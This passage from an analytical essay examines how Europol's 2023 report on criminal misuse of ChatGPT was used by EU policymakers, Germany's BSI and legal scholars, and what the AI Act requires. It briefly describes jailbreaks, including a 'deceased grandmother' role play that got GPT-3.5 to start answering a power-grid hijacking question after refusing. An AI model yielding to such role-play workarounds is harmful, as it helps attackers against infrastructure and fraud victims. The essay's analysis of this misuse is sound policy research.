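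Criminals mostly preferred the mainstream models and looked for ways around the safeguards. Europol had found in 2023 that the safeguards were often easy to get around, but by late 2024 forum members were complaining that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are useful even though people get past them. This is compatible with Europol's tests, since a method that works once in a workshop may not last long enough for a criminal business that needs it every day.

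In its 2026 assessment, Europol calls the dark web "an important hub" for malicious LLMs, citing a security company. But in the chapter on fraud, also drawing on information from industry, it writes that criminals frequently rely on public models whose safeguards they have bypassed. Europol gives no figures for sales or users in either passage.

The police operations that Europol describes are more informative. They include action against ransomware groups, a money-laundering service and the Latvian telephone business, but none against a seller of dark LLMs. The only AI business they targeted sold computer-generated images of child sexual abuse by subscription. Investigators in that case identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. Criminals can evidently make money from AI made for illegal purposes, but this business sold images rather than access to a language model.

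The trade in accounts for mainstream chatbots has done better. Hughes and colleagues describe a lively market whose users wanted cheap premium access or a way back in after a ban. By 2026 it was busy enough to attract swindlers, who sold access to Claude that they did not have. The NCSC likewise reported that the attackers of autumn 2026 used illicitly resold access or cheap open models, which anyone can download.

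Europol's forecast about dark LLMs, which it presented only as a possibility, has not come true. This matters because a company can monitor its own chatbot for misuse and close the accounts involved, including resold ones, but it cannot do this with an open model once a criminal has a copy.

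## How policymakers and legal scholars used the report

When Europol published its report, the EU had been working on the AI Act for almost two years. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law that would sort uses of AI by risk, ban a few, and place strict duties on a "high-risk" group. Europol discussed the Act in two sentences. It wrote that some people wanted general-purpose AI (AI that can do many different tasks) to count as high risk, without saying whether it agreed, and that how this would work in practice was uncertain.

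Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the Act's risk categories depend on what a system is for, and that a general-purpose system has no single purpose. A customer service department and a fraudster can use the same chatbot, so its risk category was uncertain.

### Official uses in spring 2023

Aurélia Beigneux, a French member of the European Parliament, was the first politician known to have used the report. Her written question to the Commission of 2 May 2023, *Artificial intelligence* (Beigneux, 2023), stated that Europol had warned that "various criminal organisations" were misusing ChatGPT. Europol had warned about possible crimes, but Beigneux, like some journalists, described them as actual ones. Europol's report named no criminal organisation, and its only example was Check Point's experiment.

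She asked whether the Commission planned to regulate the technology to prevent fraud, whether it would call on the companies to guarantee moderation, and what Europol and Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, would do. She did not mention the AI Act, although Parliament was then debating the kind of rule she asked about in her first question.

Two days later, Europol sent the report to the member states' delegations in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The document, 8535/23, is a one-sentence cover note with the report attached. It has no restriction on distribution and is about as long as the public report, so it probably contains that version and not the longer one for law enforcement. The Austrian parliament received its copy the same day.

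On 8 May the Council's presidency, then held by Sweden, summarised the report in note 8534/23 for COSI, the committee in which governments coordinate on internal security. The presidency was more careful than Beigneux and wrote of "potential criminal abuse cases". But it left out Europol's concession that the information was already on the internet, and it mentioned ChatGPT's tendency to give wrong answers only as something for police users to check. It also dropped terrorism from the list of crimes and added the online grooming of children.

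In COSI, the warning about criminals was a small part of a discussion about giving AI to the police. The Council of the EU note ends with five questions for the governments. One is whether they agree that the EU needs "a common strategic approach" to criminal abuse of general-purpose AI. The other four are about the police's own use of AI, including what police forces need to train AI models and a planned "sandbox" at Europol where they could do so with data from real investigations. Europol's management board had adopted the framework for such research projects in the week before the ChatGPT report came out.

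On 9 May a second French politician, the National Assembly member Thibaut François, cited the warning in a written question to the interior minister, *Danger Chat GPT et cybercriminalité* (François, 2023). He described it as a warning about a risk, which was more accurate than Beigneux's description. The question lapsed in June 2024 when the Assembly's term ended. François belonged to the Rassemblement National, whose members in the European Parliament sat in the same group as Beigneux, so their two questions are weak evidence of wide interest among parliamentarians.

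Other public bodies simply passed on the findings. The Austrian interior ministry's magazine, BMI, presented them in its May/June issue. A Hawaii state government website had already reposted part of Europol's announcement on 30 March, the same text that Euro Security carried. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, hosts undated Europol slides that link to the report. The slides list "increased criminal learning" through LLMs as a new threat, so Europol continued to present its broadest claim to other institutions.

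### The German security agency's paper

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) made more specific use of the report in *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (2023), a paper for companies and public authorities on LLMs. It came out on 3 May, five weeks after Europol's report. The paper cites Europol on CEO fraud, in which a criminal imitates a manager's writing style to make an employee transfer money, and on the claim that LLMs could help experienced attackers improve their code.

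BSI also wrote that LLMs could lower the barrier for inexperienced attackers, but it cited Recorded Future, the security company that had studied underground forums, for this claim. It cited Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on getting around safeguards by rewording a request. Europol had made both points at length. BSI did not rely on the police workshops for the claim they supported least, though its choice of sources does not mean that it disagreed with Europol.

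BSI also gave practical advice that Europol had not. A company can require employees to confirm every payment order through a second, secure channel. Banks and managers can sign their messages cryptographically so that recipients can check who sent them. Both measures work even against a perfectly written email. BSI conceded that few people use signatures because they take some effort and users have to understand them.

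The agency has since expanded the paper to cover images and video. The English edition, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), reached version 2.0 in January 2025 and cites Europol at least three times. It now has an entry on criminals who use AI to gather knowledge. Alt and colleagues write that a chatbot may make this simpler than a search engine does because the user can hold a dialogue with the chatbot, which is close to Europol's idea of "explorative communication".

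In that entry, they cite Europol for a narrower claim, that LLMs can collect information about weaknesses in particular software and hardware and how to exploit them. Europol's public report discusses learning about areas of crime in general but not weaknesses in particular products, so they credit Europol with a more technical finding than it published.

Alt and colleagues were more sceptical than Europol about the effect of LLMs on malware. They found no evidence that LLMs had noticeably increased the amount of malware. Spreading it successfully takes up-to-date knowledge of programming and security, which they thought AI could hardly replace. But they admitted that it is difficult to prove afterwards that an LLM wrote a piece of code, so the lack of evidence does not rule out an increase.

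In June 2023, the German government answered questions about ChatGPT from the AfD parliamentary group in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (Bundesregierung, 2023). It said that it had not yet formed a final view on preventing phishing emails and malware written with ChatGPT, and referred to the BSI paper. It also said that the statistics contained no offences connected with ChatGPT so far because the technology was so new. This is one of the few official statements from that spring about actual cases, but it does not show that there were none, since victims can rarely tell when AI wrote a message.

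According to the same answer, BSI had been working on generative AI since May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, and had put about 30 months of staff time into it, so the work did not begin because of Europol.

### Citations by legal scholars

Gstrein and colleagues, at the University of Groningen, cite the report once in their introduction, together with another work, to support the statement that general-purpose AI can make cyberattacks worse and is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses. The citation is fair, though the term "dual-use" is not Europol's. They argue that the AI Act moves the EU from reacting to technology towards regulating it in advance, and this argument does not depend on the report.

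The report is more central to Fiorinelli and Zucca's *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (2025). They cite Europol for the "urgent risk" that criminals will misuse generative AI, then write that neither cybercrime legislation nor the AI Act "directly addresses this specific issue". They spend the rest of the article on three kinds of possible remedies: new criminal offences, laws requiring AI companies to reduce misuse, and voluntary steps by the companies.

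Fiorinelli and Zucca consider generative AI a possible "game changer" because it could let a person with little technical knowledge work alone, whereas criminals who buy attacks as a service still depend on other people. This is a more specific version of Europol's argument about the skill barrier, and the evidence from underground forums weakens both in the same way.

Europol's public report gives no figures, so Fiorinelli and Zucca cite two tests by the fact-checking company NewsGuard, which asked ChatGPT to write texts promoting 100 false stories. ChatGPT did so for 80 of them with GPT-3.5 in January 2023, and for all 100 with GPT-4 in March. Europol also found no improvement in its follow-up check of GPT-4. NewsGuard tested only disinformation, but its results make it less likely that Europol had picked unusual cases.

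They also tested a way around the safeguards. In May 2024, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 refused a direct question about hijacking power grids but began to answer when they asked it to play a deceased grandmother telling a bedtime story. Europol had listed this kind of role play among the common workarounds 14 months earlier. A single example on a model that was already old does not show how often the trick worked or whether the answer would have helped an attacker.

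### What the AI Act requires on misuse

Parliament came closest to dealing with the misuse Europol had described. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its amendments to the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, systems like ChatGPT would have to "ensure safeguards against generating illegal content". Even this would have covered only some of Europol's examples, because the text of a phishing email may contain nothing illegal, although sending it to a victim is part of a crime.

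General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects in the negotiations that followed. According to Gstrein and colleagues, France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged Parliament's position. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models rather than treating every general-purpose system as high risk, an idea Europol had been uncertain about. It also omits Parliament's general duty to prevent illegal content.

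Under Article 53, companies that provide such models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties is aimed at crime. Article 55 adds stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must then:

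- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model against cyberattacks.

Recital 110, in the explanatory introduction to the EU's AI Act, lists intentional misuse and help with hacking among the risks that deserve attention. It also mentions lower barriers to entry, the central idea of Europol's warning, but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary fraud fits less easily among these risks. The voluntary code of practice that has accompanied the rules since July 2025 names four systemic risks: these weapons, loss of control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider could follow the code closely and still do little about a criminal who uses its chatbot to write false invoices.

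The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable set in 2024, the Commission's power to fine their providers began a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Act, mainly to delay the high-risk rules.

Fiorinelli and Zucca are therefore right about the 2024 text if the emphasis is on "directly". The Act places duties on AI companies and does not make it an offence to use a chatbot for fraud. Dan-Ştefan Motreanu, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it would improve the EU's ability to fight organised crime that uses AI. In an article on his question, the trade news service Vixio likewise noted that such use would fall outside the Act.

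One ban in Article 5 of the Act may be an exception. It covers AI systems that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm. A voice chatbot that talks victims into a fake investment might fall under this ban. The ban is less likely to apply when a criminal sends a phishing email written by ChatGPT, because the criminal deceives the victim and the system only supplies the words.

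The gap in criminal law is also smaller than it seems. Fraud and extortion are crimes whatever tool the offender uses. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who intentionally make or sell programs designed mainly for such attacks, whether a person or an LLM wrote the code. It is less clear whether a dark LLM counts as such a program, since it can also write harmless text.

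One government took a similar view in its reply to a Council of Europe questionnaire on AI and criminal law, saying that the general rules apply for now when someone commits a crime with the help of AI. It added that legal scholars see uncertainties, beginning with whether an AI system can be a legal person. That question hardly affects Europol's examples, which all involve a human offender.

A special offence of using AI for fraud would add little, because the fraudster is already liable. Duties on AI companies could do more, because companies can stop some misuse before a crime happens. They cannot, however, stop the misuse of downloaded open models or dark LLMs.

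### Citation and influence

Officials and scholars cited the report, but that does not mean it changed the law. It came out early enough to do so, eleven weeks before Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act. COSI also offered a route into the negotiations. Justice and home affairs ministers were not responsible for the Act, but in February 2023 the presidency had urged governments to agree on their internal security positions and bring them into the working groups negotiating it.

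The available evidence suggests that Europol's report did not prompt the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI. The debate about such systems predated the report, as Europol's remark on the high-risk proposals shows. The member states' governments had included rules for them in their joint position of December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. Gstrein and colleagues attribute the later urgency to ChatGPT's popularity, which surprised EU legislators in 2023. Parliament's summary of its amendments mentions ChatGPT but not Europol. Recital 110 refers to "international approaches" that identified the risk of intentional misuse, but the phrase is too vague to trace to any one report.

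In its known lobbying on the AI Act, Europol sought room for the police to use AI tools, Computer Weekly reported. Its ChatGPT report contained no request about the Act, so legislators had no proposal from it to adopt.

Even a background note for the parliamentarians who oversee Europol left out the ChatGPT report. The Hungarian Parliament wrote the note in September 2024 for the oversight group of national and European members, which was to discuss crimes using AI that November. It covers other Europol work on the subject, including a 2020 study of how criminals could abuse AI, two annual cybercrime assessments and a 2024 report on AI in policing.

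The report may still have influenced discussion among security officials. The presidency asked about a common approach to criminal abuse in the same note that summarised Europol's findings, and nothing else in the note describes such abuse. This is the clearest sign of influence in the official documents, but it concerns cooperation between governments on internal security rather than companies' duties under the AI Act.
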